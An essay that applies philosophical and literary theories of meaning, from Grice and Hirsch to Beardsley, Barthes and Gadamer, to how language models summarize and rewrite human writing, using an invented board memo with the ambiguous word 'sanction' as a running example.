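# Whose Meaning Counts When AI Models Quote, Summarize and Recombine Human Writing

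## Authors, texts and the models that rewrite them

A language model is a computer system that learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, usually followed by further training on human or automated feedback. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Much of the work people give them starts from something a person has already written, such as a report to shorten or a letter to tidy, though people also ask for new writing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than one billion people use ChatGPT and that writing is among the leading uses. David Deming, a Harvard economist who studied nearly a million ChatGPT messages with OpenAI economists, said in Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) that most writing requests involve existing text, such as summarizing a document, critiquing an opinion piece, cutting 1,000 words to 800, or translating.

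When a model rewrites an author's text, the reader often sees only the altered version. Whether that version is good depends on what the original meant, and philosophers and literary critics have argued for most of a century about what determines a text's meaning. Here, "source" means the human-written text that a model quotes, summarizes, edits or draws on, and "output" means the text that the model produces.

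### Two questions about meaning

Suppose a model summarizes a letter, and the woman who wrote the letter complains that the summary got her wrong. To judge her complaint, one has to know both what the letter means and what the summary means. She meant something by her letter, whatever does or doesn't go on inside the model. People often confuse the two questions, typically by wrongly concluding that authors' intentions no longer matter because a model has none.

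Sometimes only the meaning of the source or only the meaning of the output is in question. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), a study of NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into spoken conversations, discusses podcasts that the tool generated from an empty PDF. Those podcasts had no source, so we can ask only what the output means. The same study remarks that with AI-generated texts "authorial intention may be gone, but everything else remains". This describes the podcasts, but the documents that people ordinarily upload still have authors. A photocopy is the reverse case, because only the meaning of the original is of interest.

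"Meaning" can refer to what an agent means or to what a word-token means, a token being one particular occurrence of a word on a page or screen. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) draw this distinction in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where they imagine a page that flies into a malfunctioning photocopier and is copied by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody meant anything by making the copy. Similarly, an output could have a meaning even if the model that produced it means nothing. Whether outputs do have meanings is disputed, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that they don't. By contrast, Lederman and Mahowald take it as uncontroversial that the human writing in a model's training text is meaningful. The disagreement about these sources is over what makes them mean one thing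 and not another.

### What a speaker means and what the words mean

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Alice asks Bill whether he wants to go to the cinema, and Bill answers, "I have to work." His words mean that he has to work, and they would mean the same if he were explaining to a neighbor why he was up at five. But here Bill also means that he isn't coming. Philosophers call what the words mean "word meaning" or "sentence meaning", and what Bill means by them "speaker meaning". The refusal isn't part of the sentence's meaning, because Bill could have added "but I'll skip it and come anyway" without contradicting himself.

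The British philosopher Paul Grice gave speaker meaning its standard analysis in 1957. A speaker means that *p* by an utterance if the speaker intends

- that the hearer come to believe *p*,
- that the hearer recognize this intention, and
- that this recognition be the hearer's reason for believing *p*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), Grice held that what a speaker means on an occasion is determined entirely by what the speaker intends. Suppose Bill tells Alice that he isn't coming. He wants her to believe it, wants her to see that he wants this, and expects her to believe it because she sees it. Grice thought the words still matter because they are how the hearer learns what the speaker intends.

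When Alice reports the exchange to a friend, she can say "Bill says he has to work", which stays close to his words, or "Bill can't come", which conveys what he meant. Either will do, because Bill's words, his intention and Alice's understanding of him are all consistent. Most reported speech is like this, so people don't ordinarily need a theory of it.

Writers and readers agree on meaning less reliably than speakers and listeners do, because the writer is usually absent when a reader gets stuck. The main theories differ over what determines a text's meaning. Intentionalists hold that what the author meant fixes it, wholly or partly. Anti-intentionalists hold that the words, the conventions of the language or the readers fix it instead. They can accept that authors mean things while denying that a text means something just because its author meant it. Hypothetical intentionalism, a compromise,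 holds that a text means what a suitably informed reader would best suppose its author had in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* traces all of these theories to debates about art, and about literature in particular. A theory developed for poems and novels may not suit a quarterly report, but a report also has an author, words and readers that could determine its meaning.

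### How a model comes by human text

Human writing reaches a model's output by two routes, the first of which is training. Developers run a model over an enormous body of text, and at each step a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its behavior, so that it predicts the next word a little better. As Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain for a legal audience in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the weights store statistical relationships, which the model uses to generate text by a process that often involves chance. For some works, these relationships are so strong that the model can reproduce the original verbatim or nearly so. Researchers call this memorization, and they have extracted long passages of published books from models.

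Those researchers were trying to get the passages out. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) instead measured how much online text the models of that time reproduced in response to ordinary requests. On average, 8 to 15 percent of their output matched online text word for word in strings of at least 50 characters. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words of English, so stock phrases can account for some of the overlap.

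The second route is through a document the model is given to work from. A user pastes in a contract, or a search tool fetches a web page, and the model generates its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the document, the user's instruction and the output so far. Most summarizing works this way. It makes accuracy much easier to check, because a reader can compare the output with the source. That comparison is usually impossible with training text, because the user doesn't know which of many millions of documents shaped a given sentence, and often no single one did.

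A model can also use these routes together. When it summarizes a hospital letter, it takes the patient's details from the letter, but it relies on training for its vocabulary and for what it has learned about how summaries look and what hospital letters usually contain.

It also matters what the model does with a source, which is mostly copying, reporting, editing or blending. Copying reproduces the source's own words, either in quotation marks or, as can happen with memorized text, with no sign that they are someone else's. Reporting conveys the content in different words, at about the same length (paraphrase) or more briefly (summary). Editing changes a text that remains the author's, for example by correcting the grammar or sharpening an argument, and the author sends it out under his own name. Blending combines several sources into one text, and a reader may be unable to tell which part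 came from which source.

These categories overlap. Cutting 1,000 words to 800 is editing if the author then publishes the shorter version, and reporting if a colleague reads it instead of the original. Copying can also overlap with blending. In the most extreme responses in the 2024 measurements, nearly all of the text matched existing writing online, and the model had often combined passages from several places.

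### The supplier memo

One invented example recurs throughout. In a badly written memo to a company's board, a manager writes, "The board should sanction the new supplier." The manager has a complaint against the supplier and means that the board should penalize it. But the memo never states the complaint, and the rest of it reports that deliveries have come on time and costs are down. A careful reader who has only the memo will take the sentence to mean that the board should approve the supplier. A board member with no time to read the memo asks a language model for a summary.

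"Sanction" belongs to a small class of English words that are their own opposites. Merriam-Webster's *Words that are Their Own Opposites* traces how it got there. The word first referred to an oath, then to anything that would compel someone to moral behavior, as an oath might, and finally to both approval and penalty, since either can push a person or a country to behave better. Both senses are in current use, and Merriam-Webster's entry for *sanction* gives both for the verb. So the manager has not misused the word, as someone would by typing "hire" to mean "fire", or by privately deciding that "sanction" means "invite to lunch". "Penalize" is an accepted meaning of "sanction", but the manager has given the reader no way to tell which meaning was intended.

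The intention, the words and the hearer's best guess all agreed in Bill's reply, but they differ in the memo. The manager intended a penalty, the word can mean either a penalty or an approval, and the evidence on the page favors approval. Reading more carefully doesn't help, because the fact that would correct the reader is in the manager's head and not in the memo. A more attentive reader, human or machine, notices the good results more fully and becomes more confident of "approve".

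The model still has to write something. It can write that the memo recommends approving the supplier, which the evidence supports, though it is the opposite of what the manager wants. It could instead write "penalize", but it would need a reason to, and there is none in the memo.

Keeping the word "sanction" is less safe than it looks. A one-line summary leaves out the good results, which were the reader's only evidence that the word meant "approve". The board member might then read "sanction" as "penalize", which is what the manager meant, even though the summary contains less information than the memo did. If the board member wants the summary in a language that has a separate verb for each sense, the model can't keep the word at all.

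The summary could also point out the ambiguity, but English is full of words with second senses that the context rules out, and a summary that flagged all of them would be unreadable. Judging by the memo, this appears to be one of those words. But the board's vote may depend on which sense the summary uses. Which summary is right depends on what the memo means, and theories of meaning disagree about that.

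### Fidelity and truth

A summary can also be right or wrong about the world. Fidelity, which the technical literature calls faithfulness, is how well an output preserves the content of its source, whether or not the source is correct. Truth is agreement with the world. Suppose a pupil's essay dates the Battle of Waterloo to 1816. A summary that repeats 1816 is faithful to the essay but wrong about the battle. If the summary corrects the date to 1815 without comment, it is right about the battle but misleads the teacher about what the pupil wrote.

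For some tasks the reader plainly needs fidelity to the source. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) say software that extracts clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reported, even when they conflict with medical knowledge. If the software changes them without notice, the doctor no longer knows what the patient reported. The researchers also say a summary should present a controversial claim as the source made it.

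Researchers who measure fidelity have to turn this distinction into rules. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) counts a sentence in a summary as supported only if the source document implies it, explicitly or implicitly. It labels a sentence "Out-Dependent" if outside knowledge supports it but the document doesn't, and "Fabricated" if neither supports it and the document doesn't contradict it. So if a summary of the supplier memo added the correct year of the supplier's founding, which the memo never mentions, the addition would be true but would still fail as a report of the memo.

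Rules like these assume that one can tell what a document implies. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* treats knowledge of the language, including how people use it in context, as background that comes with every document. That is harmless for most sentences but not for the memo, where the dispute is over whether the document implies that the board should approve the supplier. Facts about whether the supplier deserves a penalty or a ten-year contract won't settle this, because a summary has to convey what the manager recommended, even if the recommendation was foolish.

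## The view that the author's intention settles what a source means

If the manager read in a summary that the memo recommends approving the supplier, the manager would naturally protest, "That isn't what I meant." Intentionalists take this as a complaint about what the memo means. They think that if the manager is telling the truth, the summary misstates the memo. Their opponents would answer that the manager has told us only what the manager intended, not what the memo means.

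Intentionalists can draw support from ordinary conversation, where the speaker's own account of what she meant normally settles a misunderstanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some intentionalists extend this to art. They argue that if interpreting a novel is a form of conversation with its author, the reader should try to grasp what the author meant. Critics object that a novel is more like a monologue. Even if they are right about novels, their objection has little force against a memo, which somebody writes to particular colleagues to get a decision from them.

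### Grice, Hirsch and Skinner

In Grice's analysis of speaker meaning, the speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognize this intention, and to believe it because of that recognition. Grice imagined a man who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. The man intends to produce a belief, but he hides the intention, and nobody would say that he meant by the handkerchief that B was the murderer. Grice therefore required the speaker to intend that the hearer recognize the intention to produce a belief.

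He then considered Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. Herod makes no secret of wanting her to believe that John is dead. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of Herod's intentions, so he has shown her that John is dead without telling her. If he had told her, she would have had to rely on recognizing that he wanted her to believe it, which is why the last condition is needed.

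The intended effect can be an action as well as a belief, as when a speaker makes a request or a recommendation. The manager intends the board to penalize the supplier, intends the board to recognize this, and expects that recognition to be part of the board's reason for acting. The board will not recognize this intention. But Grice's conditions concern what a speaker intends, not whether the intention succeeds, so on his analysis the manager did mean "penalize".

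Whether the memo also means "penalize" is a further question. The American literary critic E. D. Hirsch gave the best-known argument that it must in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). Holloway (2025) reconstructs the argument in *A Defense of “Extreme” Intentionalism*, which defends a stronger view than Hirsch's. The rules of a language allow almost any string of words to mean several things, and they don't determine which meaning is correct. So if a text has one correct meaning, some person must have chosen it, and the only candidates are the author and the reader. Holloway rules out the reader rather quickly. The usual reason for doing so is that if a text means whatever each reader takes it to mean, nobody can misread anything, and people plainly do misread.

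Hirsch's example was the sentence "My car ran out of gas." It normally means the speaker needs fuel, but the same words could report that a Pullman railway car shot out of a cloud of argon. Hirsch thought the ordinary reading becomes the more likely one only when we suppose that a speaker probably means something by the words.

The doubtful premise is that the language and the rest of the text are never enough to narrow the choice to one meaning. In the memo they are almost enough, and they favor "approve".

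Hirsch also separated meaning from significance. He held that a text's meaning is what the author willed to convey by the words, provided the words can convey it. Its significance is how that meaning relates to something else, such as a reader's life or a later event. If the supplier goes bankrupt a month after the board meets, the memo gains a new importance, but its meaning stays the same. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who co-named the "intentional fallacy", argued that a text's meaning can change after its author dies, although a dead author can't change what he meant. Intentionalists can use Hirsch's distinction to answer him. Holloway replies that the meaning doesn't change in such cases, and that readers have either found a new significance in the text or misread it. A summarizer can also confuse significance with meaning, for example by reporting after the bankruptcy that the memo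 "raised concerns about the supplier's future".

In essays from 1969 onward, Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, drew attention to a different kind of intention, which is what an author was doing in writing a text. In one of his examples, a policeman sees a skater on a pond and calls out, "The ice over there is very thin." A listener could understand every word and still miss that the policeman was warning the skater. Skinner thought historians make this mistake with old books. Machiavelli advised princes to learn how not to be good. He was repeating a commonplace if other advice books of the period said the same, and attacking them if they said the opposite. A historian can find out which only by reading those other books, not by rereading Machiavelli more closely.

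Skinner's claim is narrower than Hirsch's. He held that an author's intentions settle what the author meant by a text, but he allowed that the text might have other meanings too. Still, he recognized that a summary can lose what the author was doing in writing the text, even if it keeps all the content. If an officer warns a skater that the ice is thin, the summary "The officer commented on the condition of the ice" is accurate but useless to the skater, because it leaves out the warning.

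### The poem on the beach

The American literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels thought that Hirsch had recognized the truth but then failed to hold to it. In *Against Theory* (1982) they claimed that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". They wanted critics to give up "theory", by which they meant any attempt to govern the reading of particular texts by a general account of interpretation.

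Their main example is a walk on a beach. You find marks in the sand that spell out a stanza of Wordsworth, beginning "A slumber did my spirit seal". You can read it and notice that it rhymes without thinking about who wrote it. This looks like meaning without intention. Then a wave washes up and draws back, and the second stanza appears below the first, beginning "No motion has she now, no force".

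Perhaps the sea is alive and wrote the marks, or Wordsworth's ghost did. Otherwise erosion made them by accident. Knapp and Michaels held that accidental marks aren't words at all and "merely seem to resemble words". On their account, you had assumed from the start that the marks had an author, probably someone with a stick, and you noticed the assumption only when the wave made it hard to believe.

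In the second half of the story, a small submarine surfaces offshore and people in lab coats climb out. One of them looks at the beach through binoculars and shouts that it worked and that they should try it again. You change your mind once more and decide that the marks were language after all. You were persuaded by evidence of an author, not by a new definition of meaning. Knapp and Michaels concluded that whether marks have an author is always a question of fact. They likewise thought that whether a computer can speak depends on whether it can have intentions, which the beach story can't settle.

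They chose a poem that Hirsch had used to show how evidence about an author could decide between critics. Cleanth Brooks had found in it a lover's horror at a girl's lifeless body, while F. W. Bateson had found consolation, because she has joined the larger life of nature. Hirsch favored Bateson's reading, arguing that Wordsworth at the time regarded even rocks and stones as in some sense alive. The literary scholar Bo Pettersson thinks P. D. Juhl, another intentionalist, inspired Knapp and Michaels's wave example. Juhl had discussed texts that a monkey types by accident or that erosion leaves on a rock.

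They objected that Hirsch defined a text's meaning as what the author intended and then recommended looking for the intention as a way of finding the meaning, which is no method if the two are the same thing. They also rejected his account of the car and gas example, in which the words have no definite meaning until somebody adds a speaker. They argued that to hear the words as a sentence is already to suppose a speaker, though we may lack information about that speaker, who could be an Earthling with a Ford or someone on a planet with trains and an atmosphere of inert gas.

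This is a helpful way to look at the memo. The manager meant something by it, and the board doesn't have enough information to know what. But the same reasoning gives a summarizer no method, because "follow the author's intention" amounts to "read the memo, and use whatever else you know about the manager". Knapp and Michaels accepted this, and said that it makes no practical difference who wins the argument about intention.

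Hobbs (1988), a researcher who worked on how computers might interpret language, reported the opposite intuition about the beach example in *Against Confusion*. To him the marks are words and do mean something, since otherwise the event wouldn't be so remarkable. He added that neither intuition is worth much, because the case is so far-fetched. A more damaging objection appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if accidental marks mean nothing, it follows only that a text needs an author in order to mean anything, not that it means whatever its author intended.

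### Michaels's restatement and the replies

Michaels (2025) returned to the argument in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, published in the online journal nonsite.org. He blames resistance to intentionalism on the mistaken idea that an intention is a private event in the author's head that comes before the text and causes it. He concedes that, if intentions were like that, it would be reasonable to ask why something in the author's head should matter more than something in the reader's. He prefers the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that an intention is part of what makes an action the action it is. On this view, a writer's intention is what she is doing in writing a sentence, not a second thing she does alongside the writing.

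Michaels adds a stronger argument than the beach example, about which language a text is in. The word "Gift" on a bottle means a present if the writer was using English and poison if the writer was using German, and you can't tell which from the letters alone. He thinks it is arbitrary to let the writer's intention settle the language but ignore it when asking how the writer used the words. A moderate can answer that this isn't arbitrary, because someone who chooses to write in English also takes on its rules.

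Michaels goes further than most intentionalists by holding that a speaker has meant something if the remark makes sense to the speaker. Wittgenstein asked whether a person could say "bububu" and mean that he will take a walk unless it rains. Wittgenstein expected the answer no, but Michaels answers yes. A member of a Wittgenstein reading group could say it to another member, who would get the joke, or could mutter it alone while looking at the clouds.

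Timothy Bewes, one of the critics Michaels was discussing, replied in the same journal with *What if?*. He grants that intentions contribute to a work's meaning but denies that they determine it. He also suspects that Michaels uses the word "intention" too broadly. If it covers every possible account of what a work means, then everyone is an intentionalist and intentionalism has no content. This seems a fair challenge to the claim that no alternative exists. It does less damage to the narrower claim about the memo, because the manager meant one thing by "sanction" and readers take it to mean another, however broadly "intention" is defined.

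The other critic, Jensen Suther, objected from the opposite side. Michaels holds that readers can't help reading for intention, so it makes no sense to tell them to. In *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, Suther answers that people can't help acting intentionally either, yet they do it well or badly, and that the same is true of reading. Suther's point is more useful for judging summaries, because a summarizer who skips half of a memo may still be trying to say what its author meant, but doing it badly.

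### How far the words limit the author

Extreme intentionalists, as Holloway uses the label, hold that the author's intention is both necessary and sufficient to fix what a text means. Moderate intentionalists hold that it fixes the meaning only when it succeeds, which requires that the words allow the intended meaning and, on stricter versions, that suitable readers could recognize it. When the intention fails, the conventions of the language decide, usually with help from the context. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Holloway's view "absolute", and keeps "extreme" for the view that a text with a failed intention means nothing.)

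The standard objection to the extreme version of this view comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument" because he chooses it to. If intention alone settles meaning, it seems that any author can make any word mean anything.

Holloway's main reply is that intending something takes more than wishing for it. The philosopher Keith Donnellan compared Humpty Dumpty to a man flapping his arms. A sane adult can't do this intending to fly, because he doesn't believe that he will. Similarly, a speaker who believes that nobody could understand him can't intend to tell anybody anything. Humpty Dumpty hasn't meant "knock-down argument" by "glory" if he expects Alice to be baffled, but he has if he explains the word to her first. People stipulate meanings in this way all the time.

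This deals with the show-off but not with the honest blunderer. Holloway imagines a patient who comes out of brain surgery unable to speak recognizably but believes he is talking as he always did. Because the patient expects people to understand him, Holloway accepts that his sounds mean what he intends, even though nobody could ever make them out. This is consistent, but many people would rather say that the patient meant something and his sounds didn't, and the extreme version rules that out.

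Moderate intentionalists can allow that an author's intention sometimes fails, but they have to say what counts as success. On a loose standard, the intended meaning must fit reasonably well with the rest of the text. If Agatha Christie had announced that Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise, no sentence in the novels would have contradicted her, but the idea has so little to do with the stories that her announcement wouldn't have made it part of them. On a strict standard, the intended meaning must be the one that a well-informed audience would most readily find.

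Either standard faces a further objection. To tell whether an intention succeeded, a reader seems to have to work out the text's meaning in some other way first, and then no longer needs the intention. Moderates reply that texts often contain ambiguities that only the intention resolves. They also say that they test for success by whether the intention fits the text or whether an audience could grasp it, so they needn't know the meaning beforehand.

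### Intentions that fail, hide or change

Slips of the tongue are the most ordinary failures to say what one means. The philosopher Sherri Irvin asks about an author who writes "cauliflower" by mistake for "broccoli". She thinks it would be absurd to conclude that "cauliflower" means broccoli there, just as we don't credit a pole vaulter with a successful vault because we can see that he was trying. Holloway answers that the comparison supports his view. If the speaker points at the broccoli and everyone understands, he has succeeded, like a vaulter who clears the bar using a shovel for a pole. But Holloway also says that the speaker can mean broccoli when nobody notices the slip, and in that case the vault has failed, because nobody has understood him.

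Misprints are harder to explain on this view. Hobbs recalls a *New York Times* article whose writer meant to say that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried a message in the form of a plaque, but the newspaper printed "plague". Readers laugh because they understand the printed sentence to mean something nobody meant. Holloway can say that they are enjoying what the words mean in English, which he distinguishes from what the author meant. Knapp and Michaels can't say this so easily, because they deny that words have any meaning apart from somebody's intention.

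Another of Hobbs's examples is Japanese linked poetry, in which several poets take turns adding stanzas. A new stanza often forces a new reading of the one before it, sometimes changing the place, the person or even the sense of a word. The earlier stanza then has two meanings, one from its author and one from the next poet. An intentionalist can assign each meaning to the poet who intended it, because the next poet also has intentions.

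A text can also have meanings its author doesn't know about. Bewes cites Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark*, which finds the history of African Americans in works by Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those writers intended. *Presence in Language Learning Models* (Katz, 2023) describes a student who writes an essay to satisfy her teacher by stitching together phrases that sound academic. The teacher can best explain the essay as an imitation of a kind of writing the student hasn't yet mastered, but the student wouldn't recognize this as her intention.

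Michaels could reply that people can be wrong about their own intentions. A man who thinks he was only joking may come to see that he was also trying to hurt. Michaels could also reply that evidence differs from meaning. Someone who cries out in pain gives evidence that it hurts without saying so. Similarly, the student's essay is evidence of how she is learning to write, but she isn't telling her reader about that. This distinction seems right for summaries, because "The author is out of her depth" may be a good comment on an essay but isn't part of the essay's meaning.

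But if authors can be wrong about themselves, the manager's later statement "I meant penalize" is only strong evidence, not proof. And if the manager later makes peace with the supplier and tells everyone that the memo had always favored approval, Holloway would say that the manager is misreading the memo or, in effect, writing a new one, because the intention that counts is the one the manager had while writing.

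This view assumes that readers can find out what authors intended, but nobody can look into another person's mind. Hobbs points out that a reader can only form a hypothesis about the intention from what the author observably did. Intentionalists answer that people form such hypotheses constantly and are usually right. Holloway adds that whether a text has a correct interpretation is a separate question from whether anyone can discover it. That is a good answer to a skeptic, but it doesn't help a board member who has to vote.

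Another objection is that anyone who writes for the public intends readers to rely on the text alone, so looking for the author's intentions goes against those intentions. Intentionalists reply that not every author intends this, and that an author can want a text to stand on its own without wanting readers to ignore what the author meant by it. The manager surely hoped the board wouldn't need to ask, but it doesn't follow that the manager would prefer the board to misunderstand.

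### What intentionalists must say about the memo

On the extreme version of this view, the memo means that the board should penalize the supplier simply because the manager intended this and expected the board to understand it. A summarizer that reports a recommendation to approve is therefore wrong about the memo, though not careless, since it followed the words and no reader could have done better with the page alone. The same would be true if the manager had absent-mindedly typed "approve" while meaning "penalize".

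Moderates would all reject "penalize" in the case of the typing error, because "approve" can't mean that. With "sanction", the answer depends on their standard of success. Under the strict standard, the intention fails because an informed reader of this memo would more readily find "approve", so the memo recommends approval. Under the loose standard, the case is close. The word allows "penalize", and a reader who later heard about the complaint could reread the sentence that way, but the punctual deliveries and falling costs would still fit that reading poorly.

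If the strict standard is right, small differences in wording can determine whether a summary is correct. "The memo recommends approving the supplier" is correct, while "The manager wants the board to approve the supplier" is false. An extreme intentionalist would consider both sentences false.

The two views also treat evidence from outside the memo differently. Suppose the model has access to an email in which the manager complains about the supplier. An extreme intentionalist would want the model to use it, because it bears directly on what the memo means. A strict moderate would first ask whether the board could be expected to know about the complaint. If not, the email shows that the manager meant "penalize" but doesn't change what the memo means.

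## The view that the words and their readers settle it

An anti-intentionalist might treat the manager's email as evidence only about the manager, not about what the memo means. The manager could have asked for a penalty in the memo, and whether it includes that request depends on its words and on the people who read them. Courts often treat contracts this way. A tenant who has signed a lease usually can't escape a clause by explaining that he had something else in mind.

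Two groups hold this view. Conventionalists think that the shared rules of a language fix what a text means, so a reader can discover the meaning by knowing the rules and will get it wrong by ignoring them. Reader-centered theorists think that readers partly or wholly fix the meaning. Both groups leave out the author, so they are easy to confuse, but they disagree about whether a reader can be mistaken. That disagreement matters a good deal when the reader is summarizing for somebody else.

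### The argument of "The Intentional Fallacy"

In the 1940s many critics explained poems by studying the lives of poets. Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, argued that this was a mistake. W. K. Wimsatt was a literary critic and Beardsley a philosopher. They asked how a critic could find out what a poet was trying to do, and offered a dilemma:

- If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do, and the critic has no need to look elsewhere.
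- If the poet failed, the critic can search letters and diaries for the intention, but will find one that never took effect in the poem.

Either way, evidence of intention from outside the poem doesn't help. The original essay used the word "success" for what is being judged in a poem, which sounds like a point about quality. *Intentional fallacy and its slipstream* (Grüttemeier, 2022) reports that Wimsatt said in 1968 that he and Beardsley should have written "either the meaning or the value".

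The weak point is the assumption that a successful intention always shows on the page. Suppose the manager had sent the same memo to a board that already knew about the complaint. Every member would have understood "penalize", so the manager would have succeeded, yet a stranger who found the memo ten years later couldn't have told from the text what the manager meant. A conventionalist can answer that the board's shared knowledge was public, so using it doesn't require access to the manager's private thoughts. That is reasonable, but it means "the poem itself" has to include much of what its first readers knew.

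Wimsatt and Beardsley counted grammar, dictionaries and the rest of literature as internal evidence of a poem's meaning, because anyone can consult them. External evidence included a poet's private revelations, such as "to what lady, while sitting on what lawn" he wrote. An intermediate kind covered the special meanings a word had for an author or the author's circle. They thought a critic could make moderate use of these meanings, since an author's use of a word is part of that word's history. They admitted that the boundaries between the three kinds are not sharp.

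They also compared judging a poem to judging a pudding, which we do by eating it, not by asking the cook what she had planned. They said a poem belongs to the public because it is made of language, which belongs to everybody.

Wimsatt and Beardsley wrote in the essay that practical messages, unlike poetry, "are successful if and only if we correctly infer the intention". The manager's memo is a practical message, so it fails if the board approves the supplier. That failure doesn't show that the memo means "penalize", because a message can fail by saying something other than what its author wanted to say.

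### Beardsley's later arguments

Beardsley defended this view for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics* reports his example of a sculptor who mounts a large twisted piece of polished teak at an angle and announces that it symbolizes Human Destiny. Viewers look carefully but cannot see this in it. If the sculptor's word decided the meaning, another sculptor could copy the piece, label it "Spirit of Palm Beach, 1938", and be equally right. A statue of a man in a cage could symbolize human destiny, because people already associate confinement with that theme.

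Beardsley thought sentences work similarly. What a sentence means depends on how a whole community uses its words, so an author can be wrong about what his own work means. A. E. Housman denied that his poem "1887" was ironic, but Beardsley thought he was probably wrong. The poem sets the words "God save the Queen" beside the soldiers who died saving her.

In a later book he gave three short arguments against identifying a text's meaning with its author's meaning. The first was that a misprint, like the "plague" aboard Pioneer 10, can have a meaning no author intended. His own example was a man "filled with righteous indigestion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that such errors make sense to us only because most sentences have authors who meant them.

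Beardsley's second argument was that the meanings of words change. His example was a line from a poem of 1744, "He raised his plastic arm", which he said had acquired a new meaning since people began making things out of plastic. This is a bad argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with the Christmas carol that calls on singers to don their "gay apparel", which hasn't become a call to dress in drag. Beardsley seems to have given up the argument later, and conventionalists don't need it. They can say that the conventions that count are those in force when the author wrote. A summarizer who follows that rule won't take "plastic" in the 1744 poem to mean the modern material.

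The third argument, the best of them, is that a text can have meanings its author never noticed and so can't have intended. A manager might write "we have never missed a payment to this supplier except in March and June" without noticing that they have admitted to missing two payments. A summary that reported the two missed payments would be accurate, whatever the manager had in mind.

These arguments show that what a text means can differ from what its author intended, which refutes the view that the two are the same. They don't rule out intention as evidence of meaning, and Beardsley himself granted that it is indirect evidence. A tall father's son is more likely to be tall, but the way to find out is to measure the son. Similarly, authors usually write what they mean, so an author's intention gives some reason to expect a certain meaning, but the reader still has to check the text.

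The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a dictionary is as much outside the poem as a diary is, and that Beardsley never explained precisely why one gives direct evidence and the other doesn't. It suggests that the real dispute is about whether an intention counts in its own right. If an act is a lie, that counts against it even when something else, such as saving a life, outweighs it. An author's intention might likewise count toward a text's meaning without deciding it, though neither side has settled whether it does.

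In 1982 Beardsley tried a different defense, based on what people do with words, such as warning, accusing or promising. When Wordsworth wrote "Milton! thou shouldst be living at this hour", he knew Milton was dead and couldn't hear him. Beardsley concluded that Wordsworth wasn't addressing Milton but representing someone who addresses him. He thought we read poems and novels the way we watch a mime. We can tell what the mime is imitating from the performance and our shared conventions, without asking the mime.

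This defense fits some literary works better than others. It fits Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* poorly, because Pope seems to be giving his own opinions in verse. It doesn't fit a memo at all, because the manager really is making a recommendation to readers who can act on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Beardsley as ambivalent about nonfiction. He still denied that the writer's intention fixes the meaning, but he accepted that people use nonfiction to perform real acts of recommending and warning. To tell which act a writer is performing, readers often need to know the situation in which the text was written, and this lets in more outside evidence than he first wanted.

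### Barthes and Foucault

"The Death of the Author", a 1967 essay by the French critic Roland Barthes, opens with a sentence from Balzac's story *Sarrasine*. The sentence is about a castrato disguised as a woman, and it praises Woman for her sudden fears and irrational whims. Barthes asks who is speaking. It could be the story's hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author professing literary ideas about femininity, or the received wisdom of the age. Barthes says we can never know, because writing consists of several voices that nobody can separate.

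Barthes concluded that a text is a mixture of earlier writings, which come together and take on meaning in the reader. This gives actual readers less power than people often suppose, because he described his reader as having no history, biography or psychology. No such person exists, so we can't use his claim to decide what to do when two real readers disagree.

Michel Foucault's lecture "What Is an Author?" (1969) is often taught alongside Barthes's essay, but it addresses a different question, which is what an author's name does. Shakespeare's name would work as before if we learned that he wasn't born in the house tourists visit, but not if we learned that he didn't write the sonnets. An author's name groups texts together and indicates how readers should treat them. Foucault called this role the "author function" and thought it also restrains readers, who use the idea of an author to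 rule out meanings they don't want. He expected the author function to disappear as society changed.

An intentionalist could accept nearly all of this. An author's name can affect how people handle a text whether or not the author's intentions fix its meaning. Foucault also denied that every piece of writing has an author in his sense. He held that a private letter has a signer and a contract has a guarantor, but neither has an author. On this view the memo has a signer too, and the board knows from the manager's name who will answer for the recommendation. A summary that begins "It has been suggested that" could keep all of the memo's content but leave out who will answer for it.

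### Gadamer and Fish on the reader's part

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that readers contribute to a text's meaning but don't control it. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that a reader always starts with expectations from her own time and upbringing, and that she couldn't understand anything without them. She guesses at the sense of the whole and revises her guess when a passage doesn't fit. Gadamer called the outcome a "fusion of horizons", where a horizon is what a person can see from where she stands. He thought that later readers understand a text differently, and not necessarily better, because each period brings new expectations.

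He took judges as a model. For a judge, working out what a statute requires in a particular case is part of understanding the statute, not a separate step that comes afterward. A board that has to vote is in much the same position.

Hirsch objected that if meaning shifts with the reader's situation, there is nothing stable for a reading to be right or wrong about. He thought Gadamer had confused meaning with significance. Gadamer answered that readers who are prepared to learn from a text will find that it contradicts some of their expectations. This rules out careless readings but gives no way to decide between two careful ones.

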